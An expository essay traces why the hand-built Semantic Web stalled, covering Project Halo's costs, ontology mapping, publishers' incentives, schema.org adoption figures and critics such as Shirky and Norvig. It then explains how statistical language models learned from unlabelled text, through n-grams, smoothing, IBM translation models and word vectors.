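Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either rival's but gave it no measurable advantage. This counts against Lenat's idea that the more knowledge a system contains, the easier it is to add more, although four months may have been too short for the team to make use of it. SRI got more help from the four chemists it employed, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary for the engineers to encode. The other teams later said they would use experts too if they started again.

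The organisers estimated that each team had spent about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 in all. In Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, Mark Greaves, who joined Halo in 2005, named that cost as one of the pilot's two big shortcomings. *Project Halo Update* (2010), by Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, describes how the next phase tried to let scientists enter the knowledge themselves. The teams had earned a respectable mark on a narrow syllabus with hand-written knowledge, but the method was too expensive to extend to most of science.

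### The cost of agreement

The price would matter less if groups could reuse each other's work, but Halo's teams had difficulty reusing even their own. SRI reused less of its existing library than it had hoped, and Cycorp had yet to show that it could merge its new chemistry knowledge back into the main Cyc system.

Early Semantic Web ontologies were hard to maintain and reuse, partly because developers often modelled a subject ad hoc. Research on ontology design did not yet offer them much practical help. Linked data avoided much of this work, but its simple descriptions made datasets harder to combine, so users had to do some of the work that publishers had avoided.

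Even careful authors may divide up the same subject differently. In 1986 Lenat saw a Japanese counterpart to Cyc whose most basic distinction was between things with souls and things without. Large trees had souls and small trees did not. The system's engineers could cope by stating twice that trees need water, once for each kind. Writing a mapping, a set of rules for translating between two ontologies, is harder. Its writer would have to split Cyc's trees into two groups and decide how tall a large tree is.

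Mapping every pair of n ontologies takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings. Ten ontologies need 45 mappings, 100 need 4,950 and 1,000 need 499,500. Maintenance grows just as fast. If each of 100 ontologies changes once a year, and each change means rechecking 99 mappings, somebody has to do 9,900 checks a year. These are upper limits, because some pairs, such as a clinic's ontology and a wine merchant's, have little need of a mapping.

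Mapping all the other ontologies to a central one would reduce the number of mappings to n. In 1995 Lenat suggested Cyc for this role on the web, and Cycorp later offered a free portion, OpenCyc, for the purpose. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, and there is little sign that web agents ever used it.

A central ontology also requires everyone to accept its definitions. In *Semantic Web Ontologies* (2006), Peter Norvig thought this most likely where a few powerful buyers, such as car manufacturers, could impose a format on their suppliers. In other industries, a dominant firm does not want to help its rivals catch up, or there are too many small firms to coordinate. Some definitions are also political, and news sites will not agree on who is a terrorist and who is a freedom fighter. As Google's director of search quality, Norvig had reasons to prefer methods that worked on plain text, but the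 spread of incompatible ontologies supports his point.

### From 70 pages to the whole web

Norvig put the size of the web at 4.3 billion pages. Encoding all of them at Halo's price of $10,000 a page would have cost $43 trillion, roughly the world's economic output in 2004.

This estimate assumes that every page is as hard to encode as a chemistry textbook, that no page repeats another, and that nothing changes afterwards. The first two assumptions make it far too high, while the third makes it too low. If only 1% of pages were worth encoding, and each cost $100, the total would fall to $4.3 billion, which a group of governments could have afforded. The total depends heavily on guesses, but it always rises in proportion to the number of pages.

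Extracting facts with a program has different costs from writing them by hand. As an illustration, suppose the program costs $10 million to develop and a tenth of a cent per page to run.

| Pages | By hand at $10,000 a page | By hand at $100 a page | By program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $700,000 | $7,000 | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| 4.3 billion | $43 trillion | $430 billion | $14.3 million |

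The program is a poor choice for 70 pages, but it is the only realistic way to handle billions. It will make mistakes, and most of the saving disappears if people have to check every fact it extracts. The program is therefore the better choice only when users can tolerate some errors or there is an easy way to catch them.

Norvig suggested testing a claim by comparing how many web pages state it with how many state the opposite. Cyc's builders had assumed that people seldom write down common sense, even for children. Norvig searched for "water flows downhill", the kind of fact they had in mind, and found 1,200 pages, the first of which was a kindergarten teacher's lesson plan. "Water flows uphill" returned about 275. The downhill sentence was rare on a web of billions of pages, but 1,200 examples were enough to settle the question, and nobody had to pay an engineer to write them.

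### When curators were worth paying

The Gene Ontology, begun in 1998, shows that hand-written knowledge can be worth its cost. It provides standard terms for what gene products do, which biological processes they take part in and where in the cell they act. Curators, many of them biologists employed by public databases, read research papers and link genes to these terms, recording the evidence for each link.

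Each link can serve many users. If a curator costs $500 a day and handles one paper a day, and 1,000 laboratories use the result, each laboratory's share is 50 cents, far less than the cost of an experiment that a missing fact might misdirect. The entries also last, because a protein does much the same job from one year to the next even as biologists revise their understanding of it.

Agreement was also unusually easy to reach. Many genes have similar roles in yeast, flies and mice, so the groups running the databases for those species had a good reason to share terms, and at first only a few groups had to agree. Public grants paid for the curation, so researchers did not have to curate their own papers. Even so, programs assign many of the links, for example by copying them from similar genes.

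Lucy's clinic had few of these advantages. Its open appointments changed daily and mattered to perhaps a few hundred patients, and no public body would pay a curator to track them.

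## Why most publishers did not describe their pages for machines

Without a paid curator, the clinic in Lucy's story would have had to describe its own page. The clinic would benefit only if enough patients had agents that could read the description, but patients had little use for an agent until many clinics had published descriptions.

A simple model shows why this is a trap. Suppose that annotation costs each clinic $200 a year, and that it would save the clinic $1,000 a year in phone calls and empty appointments if every patient used an agent. Suppose also that the share of patients with agents equals the share of clinics that annotate, x. The yearly gain for a clinic that annotates, in dollars, is then

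1,000x − 200

| Share of clinics that annotate | Yearly saving | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | About $0 | −$200 |
| 5% | $50 | −$150 |
| 20% | $200 | $0 |
| 50% | $500 | $300 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $800 |

If 5% of clinics annotate, each of them loses $150 a year. Some stop, patients stop using their agents, and the remaining clinics lose even more, until adoption is back at zero. Above 20%, annotating is profitable, so more clinics join and more patients use agents. Zero adoption is therefore stable, although each clinic would be $800 a year better off if all of them annotated. If cheaper tools cut the cost of annotation to $50, it would be profitable once more than 5% of clinics took part, but the first clinic to annotate would still lose $50.

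In *Semantic Web Ontologies*, Norvig described a chicken-and-egg problem in which there is no point in building tools without the information, or in publishing the information without the tools.

Real publishers differ more than these clinics do. Some people annotate because they enjoy it, and some institutions have a duty to publish data, so adoption never fell to zero. But if such publishers made up 3% of clinics, the others would still spend $200 to gain only $30. Adoption has to be high enough among the publishers a user needs, not across the whole web. The Gene Ontology began with a handful of databases, so it could pass its threshold with very few participants.

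### Lazy, careless and dishonest describers

Under the model's assumptions, publishers will annotate their pages properly once doing so benefits them. Cory Doctorow, a writer and blogger, doubted that they would even then. *Metacrap* (Doctorow, 2001), which appeared three months after the *Scientific American* article, listed seven obstacles to reliable metadata, or data about data.

Some of the obstacles were lack of effort and inaccurate reporting. Doctorow expected at least one in ten random music files from Napster, a file-sharing service, to lack a title or artist, although users could add these with one click. On eBay, nine sellers were offering "Plam Pilots". They had misspelled the name of the Palm Pilot handheld computer, which hid their listings from most buyers. People also lie when they benefit from it, and they often describe themselves inaccurately even without that incentive.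 Families who kept diaries for a television ratings company reported watching far more high-minded programmes than a device attached to the set recorded.

The other obstacles arise from disagreement over how to describe things. A maker of small, efficient washing machines would classify washing machines first by energy consumption, while a maker of flashy ones would start with colour. Any agreed measure favours the products that score well on it. People can also reasonably describe the same thing in different ways.

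The Napster and eBay examples are anecdotes, but they expose a weakness in the model. Both groups wrote poor descriptions, even though describing a file took Napster users almost no effort and eBay sellers stood to gain from good descriptions whether or not anyone else annotated anything.

In 2001 Doctorow, one of the plan's earliest critics, was already recommending a statistical alternative. He considered evidence that people produce for reasons other than describing pages far more promising than formal schemes of description. Google, for example, counted the links to a page, and the links to the pages that linked to it, to estimate how many authors thought the page important. People can fake links too, but most authors who add one are not trying to influence a search engine.

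### Syllogisms and worldviews

In *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, the internet writer Clay Shirky (2003) argued that even honest, careful descriptions would not combine well. He described the Semantic Web as a machine for creating syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. A program could combine "the creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn" with "people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent" and wrongly conclude that Shirky had the accent. People would accept both premises in conversation, but the second is a generalisation with exceptions, and nothing in its form distinguishes it from a strict rule. A program could check each statement against its context, but it would then need to check the context too.

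Shirky also thought that shared ontologies were unattainable because every classification expresses a view of the world. The Soviet library catalogue began with the classics of Marxism-Leninism. The American librarian Melvil Dewey put all books on non-Christian religions into one category at the end of the religion section. The two schemes do not map neatly onto each other. A narrow group can agree on much more than a broad one, and Shirky saw no way to get broad agreement on a lot.

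Dan Brickley, who worked on RDF at the W3C, thought Shirky was criticizing the wrong thing. Brickley (2003) replied that many RDF applications used no elaborate inference and that nobody was building a single global ontology. RDF let people mix vocabularies whose creators barely knew one another. Newman (2003) quoted another message in which Brickley called rules "the icing on the cake" and data on the web the goal. Paul Ford, a writer who ran his own website on triples, objected in *A Response to Clay Shirky's “The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview”* that Shirky was attacking straw men. Shirky had asked how a program could tell whether one database's John Smith was another's John Q. Smith, and Ford answered that unique identifiers existed for this purpose.

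Brickley described actual practice accurately, but he concedes a great deal in his reply. Without rules and shared terms, Lucy's agent could collect facts about clinics and still not work out which were eligible. Ford's answer is weaker, because somebody must still decide whether records in two databases refer to the same John Smith, as with Hartman and Provider 4471. Drew McDermott (2003), an AI researcher at Yale whose work Shirky had praised, thought the essay underestimated the need for deduction in jobs such as converting data between formats, but he agreed that many people in the field expected too much from deduction.

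Shirky did go too far when he declared a universal standard for describing genes impossible because biologists were still arguing about what a gene is. They were, and the ambiguity later caused most of Wikidata's root conflicts. But biologists had already agreed on the Gene Ontology's terms, and Hogan and colleagues point to ontologies for diseases, drugs and phenotypes that now work alongside it.

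Shirky's forecast was better than some of the arguments for it. He predicted that machine-readable description would grow quickly, but that people would design it piece by piece, out of self-interest, without a global ontology. Bloggers, for example, had already adopted a simple tag that pointed programs to a blog's feed of new posts, and it had gone from suggestion to working software in days.

### Norvig questions Berners-Lee

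On 18 July 2006 Berners-Lee gave a keynote on the Semantic Web in Boston at AAAI, the main American AI conference. Norvig was first to the microphone afterwards. The table combines an eyewitness account, *Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web* (Montfort, 2006), with a news report that Shi (2006) posted to a W3C mailing list.

| Norvig's objection | Berners-Lee's reply |
|---|---|
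| Incompetence: millions of webmasters cannot configure a server or write correct HTML, the basic language of web pages, so RDF would be hard for them | People should not write RDF by hand; simple scripts can produce it from existing databases |
| Competition: a market leader has no reason to standardise its data | One firm opens up and others follow, as booksellers did with their titles, then prices, then stock levels |
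| Deception: people already trick search engines to sell Viagra, and less human oversight would make this easier | The Semantic Web would identify who made a statement and why others should trust it |

Berners-Lee's answer about incompetence held up best, because software now produces much of the annotation on the web. But this approach works only for facts already in a database, so a script would not have helped a clinic with a paper diary.

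The bookseller example is plausible, but booksellers' customers were already comparing shops on the web. A shop that showed its stock online could win business the same day, even if no software agent read the data. Lucy's clinic would have had to wait for patients to get agents before it benefited.

The answer about deception was the weakest. A record of who made a statement helps only if the reader has grounds to trust that source, and a spammer can keep inventing new sources. Norvig had shown an audience a site that sent one page to Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, and a different page to everyone else. Google ignored most of the descriptive tags that publishers put in their pages because they were more often misleading than helpful. In the clinic model, suppose that only a share q of annotations is honest and that the savings shrink in proportion, to 1,000qx.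 When half are honest, annotation starts to pay at 40% adoption instead of 20%. When fewer than one in five are honest, it doesn't pay even if every clinic takes part. The temptation to lie also grows as more programs rely on annotations, so wider adoption could reduce the share that is honest.

Andrew McCallum, who used probabilistic methods to extract meaning from unannotated documents, asked why the Semantic Web had no way to express uncertainty. Berners-Lee thought people would have trouble agreeing on the probabilities. Nick Montfort, who was there, was not persuaded, and also objected that publishing data is less fun than writing. *Berners-Lee vs. Norvig* (2006), a blog post from the following week that was sympathetic to the Semantic Web, agreed that nobody had given convincing answers on usability, spam or the business model.

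### What search engines offered

In June 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which already had the readers, offered a way out of the trap by launching schema.org, a shared vocabulary for annotating pages. The Russian search company Yandex joined that November. *Analysis of Schema.org Usage in Tourism Domain* (Balcı, Şimşek and colleagues, 2018) describes schema.org's aim as making structured data easier to publish, which could then support automated assistants. A clinic could state its name, address and telephone number with a few terms, without writing an ontology or agreeing on one with anybody.

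Publishers who annotated a page could qualify for a richer listing in search results, showing for example a product's price and star rating. Web Almanac's *Structured Data* says search engines played a significant part in the spread of annotation and made schema.org the preferred vocabulary.

The model shows why this worked. If a better listing is worth $300 a year to a clinic, its gain becomes

1,000x + 300 − 200

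A clinic that annotates alone now comes out $100 ahead, so zero adoption is no longer stable. Only the search engine needs to read the annotation, even if no patient has an agent. The search engine can also compare the annotation with the visible page and withhold the reward if they disagree.

What search engines displayed also influenced which facts publishers annotated. Google once displayed questions and answers from annotated pages in its results and later cut back the feature. By then millions of sites had adopted the terms for annotating questions and answers, according to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026). Publishers had no comparable reason to add facts that search engines did not display.

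Most publishers probably never decided whether to describe their pages for machines. W3Techs' *Usage of JSON-LD as structured data format* (2026) reports that 55.0% of websites in its survey used JSON-LD, which puts the triples in a separate block of a page's code, in August. In July, W3Techs found it on 71.4% of sites built with WordPress, 85.4% of those built with Shopify and 97.4% of those built with Wix. These differences suggest that site-building software and its add-ons supply much of the annotation. Doctorow had written that no amount of ease of use would end people's laziness, but publishers whose software supplied the annotation did not have to write it themselves.

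### Counting the annotated web

People have measured adoption in several ways, so the figures don't form a single series. Norvig's count, from no later than May 2006, was about 200,000 files with .rdf, .owl and a few similar extensions, or 0.005% of the web. Of the measures, this one was closest to the original plan because it included ontologies, but it missed triples inside ordinary pages or databases.

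The Web Data Commons project counts pages that contain annotations in any of several formats, including some much simpler than RDF. It uses large public collections of web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit. Brinkmann (2025) gives the figures for 2010 and 2024, and earlier announcements by Primpeli, the University of Mannheim and Brinkmann give those for the years between.

R. V. Guha, who had worked on Cyc with Lenat before helping to found schema.org, published another estimate with colleagues in 2015. It counted only pages that used schema.org terms, which made up over 30% of the sample. Petrova and colleagues give the figure as more than 31%.

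| Year | Counted as annotated | Share of pages | Share of websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2006 | RDF and OWL files | 0.005% | – |
| 2010 | Pages with any of several formats | 5.7% | – |
| 2015 | Pages with schema.org terms | Over 30% | – |
| 2017 | Any of several formats | 38.9% | 28.4% |
| 2018 | Any of several formats | 37.1% | 29.3% |
| 2019 | Any of several formats | 37% | 37.2% |
| 2020 | Any of several formats | 50% | 44.3% |
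| 2023 | Any of several formats | 50.6% | 42.9% |
| 2024 | Any of several formats | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| August 2026 | Websites with JSON-LD | – | 55.0% |

The top two rows count different things, so the more than thousandfold difference between them over about four years does not measure growth in annotation. Even within Web Data Commons, some of the changes may come from measurement. The number of sites with RDFa, an older format, rose from 1.3 million in 2018 to 3.3 million in 2020, then fell to 400,000 in 2024, and publishers are unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly. Surveys also disagree about RDFa. W3Techs found generic RDFa on 39.1% of websites in February 2026, while the 2024 figure from Web Data Commons works out at about 1%.

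Annotation was rare in 2010, common by 2015 and present on about half of pages by 2020, after which it nearly levelled off. Annotations also became more detailed. Pages with JSON-LD averaged 10 triples in 2015 and 57 in 2024. Between 2017 and 2024, the number of sites describing products rose from 581,000 to 3.3 million, and the number describing local businesses from 231,000 to 1.5 million.

Very little of this resembles an ontology. In June 2026, schema.org released usage counts from Google's crawl (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). The dataset counts domains rather than pages and groups the totals into broad ranges (*About Usage Statistics*). The vocabulary has 958 types, but only 12 appear on more than 10 million domains, while 485 appear on fewer than 1,000. Several of the 12 describe parts of a website, such as a page, a search box or the trail of links that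 shows where a visitor is, and a reasoner can derive almost nothing from a statement that something is a web page.

Linked data has to be counted separately because its unit is the dataset. The linked data cloud, a diagram of published datasets and the links between them, showed about a dozen datasets in 2007 and about 200 in 2010. A single dataset could hold millions of triples, so the datasets held far more information than their number suggests. But a few hundred libraries, universities and government bodies could produce all of it without any contribution from ordinary publishers.

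### FOAF and the social networks

FOAF, short for "Friend of a Friend", tested whether individuals would describe themselves. It was an RDF vocabulary that Brickley helped create, and people could use it to publish a file with their name, interests and acquaintances. In 2010 it had little more than a million users, while about half a billion people had entered much the same information on social networks.

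Social network users filled in long forms about themselves because their friends could see the result at once, while a FOAF file had few readers, so laziness cannot explain a gap of roughly 500 to one. Like FOAF, social networks needed enough users to be useful, but they could reach that point in one small group at a time. Facebook began at a single university, where a few hundred students were enough to make it worth joining.

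The networks did not need a precise shared meaning for "friend" either. Shirky had complained that the word meant very little on Friendster, an early network. Brickley replied that FOAF could allow subtler descriptions, based on the photos, events and projects that friends share. This was a sensible design, but hundreds of millions of people were content with the vague term.

### What a forecaster could have read from the counts

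In 2006, five years after the *Scientific American* article and two years after OWL became a standard, a forecaster had Norvig's figure of 0.005% of the web. Even if Norvig had missed 99 files for every one he found, the total would have been 0.5%. That low share did not rule out later success, because every technology starts small and a single count gives no growth rate. The lack of any reward for publishers who went first was more informative. Bloggers had shown that publishers would adopt a machine-readable tag within days if it was simple and immediately useful. A reasonable forecast was that ordinary publishers would not write RDF for agents that did not exist, but might add simple tags if a large company gave them a reason.

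By 2010 the forecaster could also compare FOAF with the social networks, which gave strong evidence that people would supply structured facts to a company's website but not publish them as triples. Linked data was growing quickly, though mostly among institutions. The Web Data Commons figure of 5.7% was not yet available, because the project announced its first results in 2012. Expert opinion was little help, because respondents to Anderson and Rainie's survey, *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (2010), leaned only slightly towards the sceptics.

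In 2015, more than 30% of pages carried annotations, but search engines were still the main users of them. The Semantic Web plan was for agents that used ontologies to combine facts from many sites, and the annotations contained few of the facts an agent would need to book an appointment. A skeptic who had bet only on the share of annotated pages would have had to concede. A forecaster should have become more confident about simple annotation but hardly changed their view of the original method.

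These counts showed that the hand-built method had too few page descriptions to work with. Nobody could have predicted from the counts that statistical methods would win, because they did not measure whether programs would learn to manage without those descriptions.

### Whether incentives were the main obstacle

Petrova and colleagues give incentives as the main reason publishers did not annotate their pages, but in their introduction they call the agents the primary bottleneck. Agents, they argue, could not reason well enough to support applications that would make annotation worthwhile.

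The two explanations are compatible if weak agents caused part of the incentive problem. In the clinic model, agents worked well enough to save each clinic $1,000 a year. If unreliable agents could save a clinic only $150, the $200 cost of annotation would exceed the savings even if every patient had an agent.

Schema.org offers partial evidence that publishers' lack of incentive was not the only obstacle to the Semantic Web. After 2011 publishers had a reason to annotate their pages, and about half of all pages eventually carried some annotation, but agents like Lucy's still did not appear until language models could interpret ordinary text.

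Petrova and colleagues could fairly answer that search engines rewarded publishers for describing the wrong facts. PPC Land reports that the schema.org type for a medical clinic appears on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains, as does the term for whether a doctor is accepting new patients. Most of the more detailed medical terms appear on fewer than 1,000. Nobody rewarded clinics for publishing their open appointments or the conditions of each insurance plan, so the full Semantic Web plan was never properly tested on the open web.

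Biomedicine came closer to one, but agents like Lucy's did not appear there either. Incentives were probably the main reason so few pages had annotations before 2011, but not the main reason the agents were missing.

An agent that can read ordinary text also changes publishers' incentives. The clinic has already written a page for its patients, so making it readable to the agent takes almost no extra work. The first patient with such an agent can use it on every clinic that has a website, so no clinic has to prepare its pages before patients have agents.

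## How statistical systems learned from text that nobody had labelled

An agent that reads a clinic's ordinary web page needs a model of ordinary language. The first useful models did little more than count words. Suppose the whole training text is three sentences from clinics' websites.

- Hartman accepts Plan P
- Hartman accepts new patients
- Ruiz accepts Plan Q

"Accepts" occurs three times and "Plan" follows it twice, so the estimated probability of "Plan" after "accepts" is 2/3. To score a whole sentence, a program multiplies such probabilities together, one for each word given the word before it. This works for some sentences that are not in the text, such as "Ruiz accepts new patients", because every pair of neighbouring words in them occurs there. It fails for "Hartman accepts patients". The pair "accepts patients" never occurs, so its estimated probability is zero, which makes the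 whole product zero even though the sentence is perfectly ordinary.

The usual cure is smoothing, which takes some probability from the pairs that occurred and gives it to those that did not. The simplest form adds one to every count. The three sentences contain eight different words, so the formula becomes

P(word | accepts) = (count("accepts" + word) + 1) / (3 + 8)

| Word after "accepts" | Count | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
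|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| new | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| patients | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Each of the other five words | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

More than half of the probability now belongs to words that never followed "accepts", which is too much. Practical methods move less.

Models that use more than one previous word predict better, but more of the word sequences they need are missing from their training text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^15 different three-word sequences. In *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (2000), Rosenfeld, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that a third of the three-word sequences in new newspaper articles had not appeared in 38 million words of articles from the same source. He expected that adding more text would soon stop helping. An informal estimate from IBM was that three-word models would stop improving after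 a few billion words, and some fields already had that much text.

### Learning to translate from parliamentary records

Word counts can rank English sentences, but they cannot connect English to another language. For that, researchers at IBM used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French because Canadians need them in both. Their method, which Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues set out in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* in 1993, translates a French sentence f by searching for the English sentence e that maximises

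P(e) × P(f | e)

This is the noisy-channel formula. It treats the French sentence as an English one that a noisy channel has garbled, and the program tries to recover the original. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f). Because the French sentence is fixed, P(f) is the same for every candidate and the program can ignore it.

The first factor, P(e), is a language model, which is trained on English text alone. The second is a translation model, which is trained on sentences paired with their translations. Because the two are separate, the translation model can be crude. Given "la maison bleue", the simplest of IBM's translation models scores "the house blue" and "the blue house" equally because it ignores word order. The language model then favours "the blue house".

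The parliamentary records show which sentences correspond but not which words do. The simplest model, Model 1, works out the word pairings as follows.

1. Assume that every French word is an equally likely translation of every English word.
2. In each pair of sentences, divide each French word among the English words, in proportion to the current probabilities.
3. Add up these shares over all the sentences and turn the totals into new probabilities.
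4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

Two tiny pairs are enough to try this on: "la maison" with "the house", and "la porte" with "the door".

| Round | "the" → "la" | "the" → "maison" | "house" → "la" | "house" → "maison" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

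After one round, the program rates "la" and "maison" as equally likely translations of "house". But "the" occurs beside "la" in both pairs and beside "maison" in only one, so each further round links "maison" more strongly to "house". With enough rounds, the probabilities of the two correct pairings, "the" with "la" and "house" with "maison", approach 1.

IBM ran its models on 1,778,620 pairs of English and French sentences. The vocabularies allowed 2.4 billion word pairings, all equally likely at the start, and about 1.7 million remained after twelve rounds of training. The most probable translations of "the" were "le" (0.50), "la" (0.21) and "les" (0.16). Four further models accounted for word order and for English words that produce several French ones, as "not" produces "ne" and "pas". People supplied no linguistic knowledge except rules for splitting text into words and sentences.

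The method also treated every form of a verb as an unrelated word. The French verb "manger" (to eat) has 39 forms, but only 13 occurred in the debates, so the system had no translation for the other 26, which anyone could have found in a grammar book. Brown and colleagues planned to add this kind of grammatical analysis. They wanted to combine probability with linguistics rather than replace linguistics.

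By 2005 Google was using the same general approach. Och (2005), a research scientist there, wrote that the company's entry in a public evaluation learned from documents and their translations, while many commercial translation firms still used large sets of handwritten rules.

### More text for the same algorithms

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to design a cleverer algorithm or give an existing one more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tried the second option on pairs of words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The program gets a sentence with one of these words removed and must choose which of the two belongs there. Nobody has to label the examples, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers.

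Earlier work on the task had used at most a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four kinds of learning program on increasing amounts of it and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* kept out of the training text. Each doubling of the training text added about the same number of percentage points to average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words, and the gains had not levelled off at a billion words.

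The gain per doubling depended on the words. Going from a million words to a billion is about ten doublings.

| Words to choose between | Accuracy at 1 million words | Accuracy at 1 billion words | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| then, than | 96.2% | 98.8% | 0.25 points |
| among, between | 81.8% | 90.2% | 0.84 points |

A quarter of a point sounds trivial, but over ten doublings it removed two thirds of the errors on "then" and "than".

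The choice of algorithm mattered less than the amount of text. In a companion paper from the same year, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill found that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. One program, which looked only at the word before the gap and the word after it, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers who had spent years comparing algorithms on small collections may therefore have ranked them wrongly. The result also means that the choice of algorithm still mattered once everyone had plenty of text.

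The companion paper also examined the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of a sample of these errors, the useful clue was a word that had not appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the nearby words did not show which word was correct, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your" would fit the neighbouring words almost as well. More text would not fix these errors unless the program could use more of the sentence.

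Edited text was valuable because a person had chosen each word for a reason, and labels that programs produced for themselves were a poor substitute. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, then had them label more text and kept the labels on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million.

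Google applied the same idea to much more text. In 2006 it announced, in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, that it would share word counts from a trillion words of public web pages with other researchers. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) then trained language models for translation on up to 2 trillion words, with as many as 300 billion distinct n-grams. Careful smoothing was too slow at that size, so they used a method they called Stupid Backoff. If a run of words never occurs, the program takes the score for a run one word shorter and multiplies it by 0.4. In the clinic text, "accepts patients" never occurs, but "patients" is one word out of twelve, so after "accepts" it scores 0.4 × 1/12, or about 0.03. Unlike probabilities, these scores do not add up to 1, but with enough text they worked almost as well as the best smoothing.

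Brants and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches ones by human translators. Each doubling of news text for the language model added roughly half a point. General web text, which was less like the test material, added only about 0.15 of a point per doubling, so five more doublings would have added less than a point. But the gains continued into the trillions of words. Rosenfeld was therefore too pessimistic in his forecast of where the improvement would end, though not of how slow it would become.

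### Using the data that exists

In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira concluded from this work that researchers should build on data that people produce anyway instead of hoping for annotation that would never arrive. Speech recognition and translation are harder than sorting documents by topic, yet they were the great successes of statistical methods. The three explained this by pointing out that people already need these tasks done. News agencies and the European Union translate documents every day, and broadcasters caption their programmes, so there are many examples of the complete task. Nobody outside a research group routinely labels the nouns and verbs in a sentence, so researchers have to pay for such labels, and even experts disagree about what the labels should be.

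Some of that data came from people who were not trying to describe anything. Someone who types "Apple Computer stock price" into a search engine wants a number, but the query is also evidence that companies have stock prices. A system by Marius Paşca used such queries to list the attributes of thousands of classes, which an ontology's author does by hand. About 90% of its ten highest-ranked attributes per class were correct. Another system found "kale is high in calcium" and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" among 100 million web pages and combined them using the same kind of inference a reasoner makes, although nobody had written the statements as triples.

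They also thought that the word "semantic" had caused people to confuse two problems. A hotel's booking service and a travel program can work together if both use the same formats for dates, prices and places, or formats with a known translation between them. The programs that implement those formats fix their meaning, but the meaning of a sentence in a hotel review depends on what readers already know about hotels and about each other. Standards can solve the first problem, given enough engineering and negotiation, but they do almost nothing to solve the second.

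A standard format for appointments would have helped Lucy's agent reserve one at the clinic, but it would not have helped the agent understand a note on the page saying that Hartman "can usually fit in existing patients at short notice".

Not every supporter of the Semantic Web saw this as an attack. Bergman (2009), in *Massive Muscle on the ABox at Google*, welcomed the article within days. Description logic separates the ABox, which holds facts about particular things, from the TBox, which holds the general scheme of concepts. Bergman expected Google's methods to fill the ABox very quickly. In his view, programs would supply facts such as "Hartman works at Clinic A", but the concepts would still need an ontology.

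A more critical reply came six years later in *Why the Data Train Needs Semantic Rails* (Janowicz, van Harmelen and colleagues, 2015), by four Semantic Web researchers, including Hendler. They objected that data without formal descriptions is easy to misuse. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people are more willing to support military intervention in distant countries. Distances between countries are easy to find, but most sources measure from one country's central point to the other's, which puts Russia closer to Pakistan than to neighbouring Ukraine. The list of countries may also depend on who compiled it, since Pakistan does not recognise Armenia. More data of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

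Janowicz and colleagues also objected that if nobody records what a dataset means, every new user has to clean and interpret it again. NASA had found that scientists and engineers spent more than 60% of their time preparing data. Describing the data once, at the source, would avoid that repeated work.

This argument is strong for scientific data because a column of numbers contains few clues to its meaning. Hundreds of definitions of "forest" are in use, some of them legally binding, and a program cannot determine from a table of hectares which one applies. But the publisher does the work and later users benefit, the same problem the clinics had. The argument also assumes that interpreting data will continue to take a lot of work. Once a program can read a dataset's documentation, repeating the interpretation for each user takes much less effort, although the program also repeats its mistakes.

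In their 2009 article, Halevy and colleagues also advised researchers to rely on words themselves and to avoid abstract representations with no counterpart in language, which they considered hard to learn and prone to lose information. With hindsight, this advice looks wrong, because the next advances came from such representations.

### Words as lists of numbers

An n-gram model treats "physiotherapist" as no more similar to "chiropractor" than to "mechanic", so it learns nothing about chiropractors from a thousand sentences about physiotherapists. Word vectors remove this limitation by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways.

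The simplest vectors are counts of neighbouring words. Here are some invented ones.

| Word | Near "patients" | Near "clinic" | Near "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| physiotherapist | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| chiropractor | 38 | 25 | 0 |
| mechanic | 1 | 0 | 45 |

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of counts, it runs from 0 when there is no overlap to 1 when the proportions are identical. It is 0.998 for "physiotherapist" and "chiropractor", and 0.02 for "physiotherapist" and "mechanic". An ontology's author would have recorded the same resemblance by placing "physiotherapist" and "chiropractor" under "health professional".

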